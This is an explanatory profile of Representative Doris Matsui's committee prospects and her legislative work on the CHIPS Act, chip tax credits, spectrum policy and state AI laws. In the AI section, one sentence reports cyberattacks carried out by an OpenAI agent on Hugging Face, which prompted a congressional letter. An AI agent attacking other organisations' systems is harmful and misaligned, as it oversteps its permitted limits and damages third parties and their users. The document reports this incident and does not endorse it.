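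Matsui's seniority should give her first choice of the subcommittees. The committee's 2025 roster lists her fourth among the Democrats, after Frank Pallone, Diana DeGette and Jan Schakowsky. DeGette lost her primary in June to Melat Kiros, a democratic socialist, as Quiñones (2026) reported in *DeGette, Bennet go down in defeat*, and Schakowsky did not run again. Pallone, the ranking member, is the natural candidate to chair the full committee, and whoever holds that post does not bid for a subcommittee.

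She could still lose the post if her colleagues passed over seniority, and her narrow win over a younger challenger may encourage a rival to seek it. The committee's Democrats can also redraw the subcommittees' boundaries before the bidding starts. Neither seems likely to stop her, but as of early December her chairmanship was expected but not settled. Keith wrote on 18 November only that she "could take the gavel", and the party will not formally complete its committee appointments until the new Congress meets in January.

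## Technology caucuses and work on chips, spectrum and AI

Matsui's best-known legislation concerns semiconductors, which mostly fall under committees she does not sit on. The House sent the first CHIPS bill to the Science Committee and five others, including Energy and Commerce. It sent a later chip bill to Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Matsui worked on both bills with Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who has co-chaired the High Tech Caucus with her.

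### What a co-chair can do

House members use caucuses to organise briefings, circulate letters and show that they care about a subject. A caucus has no budget, office or staff of its own, and it cannot hold an official hearing, amend a bill or send one to the House floor.

A co-chair helps choose the topics and speakers, and companies and researchers who want to reach interested members often approach her first. Many caucuses have one co-chair from each party, which gives each a regular partner on the other side when a bill needs support from both parties. But neither can make a committee chair take up the bill.

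Matsui's Republican partner on the Spectrum Caucus was Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who became chair of the full Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. The caucus seems to have lapsed. A profile on POPVOX, a site that tracks Congress, describes her as co-chair, but her office's *Committees and Caucuses* list, archived in December 2022, omits the caucus. In March 2026 she said she would "reinvigorate the Spectrum Caucus once again" and was still working out who would join, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site.

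The 2022 list includes the High Tech Caucus and also names her as co-chair of groups on national service, blood cancers, ageing and clean energy. Her website still lists her as co-chair of the High Tech Caucus, but the same passage describes a 2015 bill as current, so it is weak evidence that she holds the post now. McCaul did not run again in 2026, so Matsui will need a new Republican partner in the caucus.

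Matsui's office described her as vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in July 2025, and as co-chair of the Food Allergy Research Caucus on its home page in October 2026.

### The CHIPS Act, from bill to money

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service guide to the CHIPS Act (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023). Other governments subsidised factories, costs were lower in East Asia, and many American companies kept designing chips but paid others to make them. Members of Congress worried that a war, an earthquake or a trade dispute could cut off the supply.

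McCaul introduced the CHIPS for America Act on 11 June 2020, with Matsui as his first cosponsor. It proposed a tax credit worth 40% of the cost of chipmaking equipment and factories, falling in steps to zero after 2026. It also called for federal grants to match what state and local governments offered chipmakers. The bill gained 29 cosponsors, almost evenly split between the parties, but did not advance past introduction, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7178*.

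The idea advanced instead through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill that Congress passes every year and to which members often attach other measures. In July 2020 the House adopted a chip amendment led by Matsui and McCaul. The Senate approved a similar one the same day by 96 votes to 4, according to a statement from the industry's trade association published by EMSNow. The chip programme became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the bill.

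That law authorised the programme, but Congress did not fund it until 19 months later. The House approved $52 billion in February 2022 as part of a much larger bill, which the two chambers could not agree on. In March, Matsui, McCaul and three senators led 142 colleagues in asking congressional leaders to send the funding to President Biden quickly, according to the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui, McCaul, Warner, Cornyn, Kelly Call for Semiconductor Funding* (2022). Congress passed a narrower bill in July. Matsui voted for it, as did every other House Democrat except one, who voted "present". Biden signed it on 9 August.

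The 2022 law provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories and $11 billion for research. The rest went to defence, training and cooperation with allies. The law also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing.

### Did Matsui write it?

Matsui's office usually calls her the "co-author" of the CHIPS for America Act. She called herself "a proud author" of it in *Matsui Statement on House Passage of the America COMPETES Act of 2022* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2022).

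Neither "author" nor "co-author" is a formal title in the House, where a bill has one sponsor and any number of cosponsors. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020), lists McCaul as sponsor, "for himself and Ms. Matsui". "Co-author" is a fair description of Matsui's part, and a joint statement, *Matsui, McCaul Statement on First CHIPS Act Preliminary Memorandum of Terms* (2023), uses it for both of them. Calling her the "author" could suggest that the bill was hers alone.

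The July amendment is better evidence for her claim. She submitted it to the Rules Committee in her own name, and its design is closer to the eventual law, which kept its direct payments to chipmakers. The June bill would have sent grants to state and local governments, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–57* (2020) would have had the Commerce Department pay chipmakers up to $3 billion each. The department could have recovered the money if a project was unfinished after five years, or if the company did joint research on sensitive technology with the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

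Still, senators were advancing much the same text, and members' staff and congressional lawyers normally do the drafting. Sponsorship of the 2022 law is even weaker evidence of who was responsible for it. Tim Ryan of Ohio was the formal sponsor because Congress put the chip money into an old bill of his that funded Congress's own operations. Matsui was one of a handful of members who led the effort from the start, but there is not enough evidence to rank their contributions.

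### What the money has done

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

In March 2025, Trump urged Congress to get rid of the law. He said companies took the money and did not spend it, and that tariffs would do more to bring factories to the United States. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that federal awards should cover 4% or less of a project's cost. Only two of the 40 projects had received direct funding of 5% or less.

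Some of this criticism has merit. Several factories are behind schedule, and companies have blamed shortages of skilled workers, weak demand and the wait for federal money. But the department pays out each award as the company reaches agreed milestones, so slow spending does not show that companies took money without building.

It is harder to tell how much chip companies would have built without the subsidies. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper that found the companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its version of the funding. This suggests that the prospect of federal money influenced their plans, although it does not show how many factories depended on that money.

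The Trump administration has changed the programme more than it has cut it. As of July 2026, it had not publicly withdrawn or reduced any award. The government exchanged Intel's funding for a 9.9% stake in the company, and Congress raised the tax credit to 35% in the 2025 law that also enacted much of Trump's agenda.

Matsui can also point to a local result. On 13 July 2026 the department finalised $225 million for Bosch, the German engineering company, to make silicon carbide chips in Roseville, a Sacramento suburb. Electric vehicles use such chips to manage power. Bosch is investing more than $2 billion, according to her office's *Matsui Statement on Finalization of $225 Million Federal Investment* (2026). The federal share is therefore about a tenth, well above what Lutnick considered appropriate.

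### The STAR Act

The manufacturing tax credit covers factories and equipment but not chip design. The Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act of 2025 would add a 25% credit for design spending through 2036, according to PolicySoup's summary, *STAR Act of 2025*. A company could not also claim the general research credit for the same spending. The bill would also extend the manufacturing credit, which otherwise covers only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

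Blake Moore, a Utah Republican on the Ways and Means Committee, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research Act of 2025* (2025), and Matsui was one of its 13 original cosponsors. The trade association named her among six members who led the bill's introduction. Her office says she "leads" the bill, but "co-leads" would be more accurate.

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues for the bill in *Semiconductor Technology & Research Advancement (STAR) Act* (2025). It says that only 27% of the world's chip design takes place in the United States and that every other major chipmaking region offers a targeted incentive for design or research. China lets companies deduct 220% of what they spend on chip research.

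The association's members would receive the credit, so its case deserves some skepticism. A tax credit also rewards design work that companies would have done anyway, and some American chip designers are among the most profitable companies in the world. The association cites an official estimate that extending the manufacturing credit by ten years would cost about $8.4 billion. That estimate predates the credit's increase to 35% and excludes the design credit.

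The House referred the bill to Ways and Means on 28 January 2025, and it was still there in mid-2026 without a vote. It will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027, a few days after the manufacturing credit closes to new projects.

### Spectrum

Matsui's spectrum bills have dealt with how frequencies move from one user to another. The FCC auctions licences to use particular frequencies, but federal agencies, especially the Defense Department, use many of the ones mobile companies want. Her Federal Spectrum Incentive Act would have given agencies that gave up frequencies a share of the auction proceeds. The subcommittee approved it unanimously in 2015, but it did not become law, and she tried again in 2017.

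She had more success with a narrower problem: finding a place for the FCC to keep auction deposits. Bidders pay these deposits in advance, and the law used to require the FCC to hold them in an interest-bearing bank account. Banking rules had made such large, short-term public deposits expensive to hold, and by 2017 the FCC could not find a bank willing to take them. It could not hold an auction without somewhere to put the deposits.

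Guthrie and Matsui introduced the Spectrum Auction Deposits Act that October to let the FCC hold auction deposits at the Treasury instead. Congress included the change in a spending law in March 2018, and the first auction of high-frequency licences for 5G began that November. The POPVOX profile credits Matsui with having "authored laws that facilitated record-breaking spectrum auctions", without naming the laws. "Facilitated" is about right for this one, because it removed an obstacle to every later auction but did not decide which frequencies the FCC would sell or for how much.

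The FUTURE Networks Act would have the FCC set up a task force of companies, public-interest groups and government representatives to report on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The report would cover how companies and governments are setting the technical standards, possible uses for 6G, and weaknesses in its security and supply chains. The task force could advise but not regulate. According to a news item reproduced on Matsui's *Innovation and Technology* page, the subcommittee unanimously approved an earlier version in March 2024, but that version lapsed. The House passed the current one in April 2025. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and unless it does, the bill will lapse again in January.

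She has also promoted Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks so that equipment from different manufacturers works together. Its supporters hope it will reduce dependence on a few large suppliers, especially China's Huawei. According to Matsui's office, she, Guthrie and two other members led a letter in May 2020 asking House leaders to fund it. The 2022 chip law included a separate $1.5 billion for that purpose. At the March 2026 event where she talked about reviving the Spectrum Caucus, she argued that AI could improve how these networks perform and that the country needed both technologies.

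### Artificial intelligence

Most of Matsui's recent work on AI has defended state laws. The table separates her bills and votes from her letters and remarks, which take less effort and commit her to less.

| Date | Type | Matsui's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2023 | Bill | Led the House version of a bill on online algorithms | Lapsed both times |
| May 2025 | Vote | Voted against a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | House passed it; Senate removed the moratorium |
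| November 2025 | Letter | Co-led 81 lawmakers against putting a moratorium in the defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Remark | Condemned Trump's order against state AI laws | No direct effect |
| March 2026 | Bill | Original cosponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act | In committee |

Matsui worked with Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts on the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, which would have barred online platforms from using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. It would also have required platforms to explain to users, in plain language, what personal data their algorithms used and how, and to keep records that regulators could inspect. Opponents of such rules usually argue that disclosure helps people manipulate a platform's rankings and exposes trade secrets.

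Her fight over preemption began in 2025, when House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget bill. Her vote against the bill is weak evidence of her views on AI, because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending and every Democrat opposed it. Her office says she led the opposition to the moratorium, but this is hard to verify because many others fought it too. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, and 17 Republican governors had opposed it, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

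On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some BEAD broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Matsui called the order "illegal federal coercion, plain and simple" and "a gift to big tech" (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2025). She later made a serious legal argument to NTIA that Congress had never enacted such a condition on the broadband money.

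The GUARDRAILS Act, introduced on 20 March 2026, would repeal the order. Don Beyer of Virginia sponsored it, and all 34 cosponsors were Democrats, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8031*. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees and had no realistic chance of passing under a Republican majority. Even if a Democratic House passed it, Trump could veto it. In a joint release from Beyer's office, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House*, Matsui promised not to let the administration "weaponize broadband funding to bully states".

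The same day, the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would also protect developers from some lawsuits and create no new federal regulator, and that technology companies praised it. The administration mainly argues that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and hurts start-ups. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, adds that Congress should act because a lawsuit can remove only one state law at a time, and only if a court finds that law unconstitutional.

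"A gift to big tech" is not an adequate answer to the argument against a patchwork of state laws, because a large company can follow 50 sets of rules more easily than a new one can. Matsui's stronger point is that no federal framework exists, so removing state laws now would leave people with little protection. That is a good objection to a moratorium, but a weaker one to a law that replaces state rules with strict federal ones.

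She has not made clear whether she would accept that trade. In the March release, Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress had a responsibility to establish a national framework, while Matsui spoke only about the order and the lack of federal protections. A bipartisan draft bill circulated in 2026 would largely stop states from regulating AI developers, according to the ACLU, which opposes it. Matsui's view of the draft is unclear. Her position on selling advanced AI chips to China is also unclear, since the 2020 chip amendment restricted joint research and licensing by subsidised companies, not exports.

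Some of her colleagues have turned to the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. On 16 September 2026, Beyer and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts led a letter urging House leaders to pass AI legislation before "true catastrophes occur". The letter followed cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists ten signers, and Matsui is not among them. With so few signers, she may simply not have been asked.

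Her statements on Trump's order mention "real, evolving risks" and AI becoming more powerful, but not catastrophic accidents or people losing control of AI systems. The statements were about who should regulate AI, so they do not show whether she dismisses those dangers or shares her colleagues' alarm.
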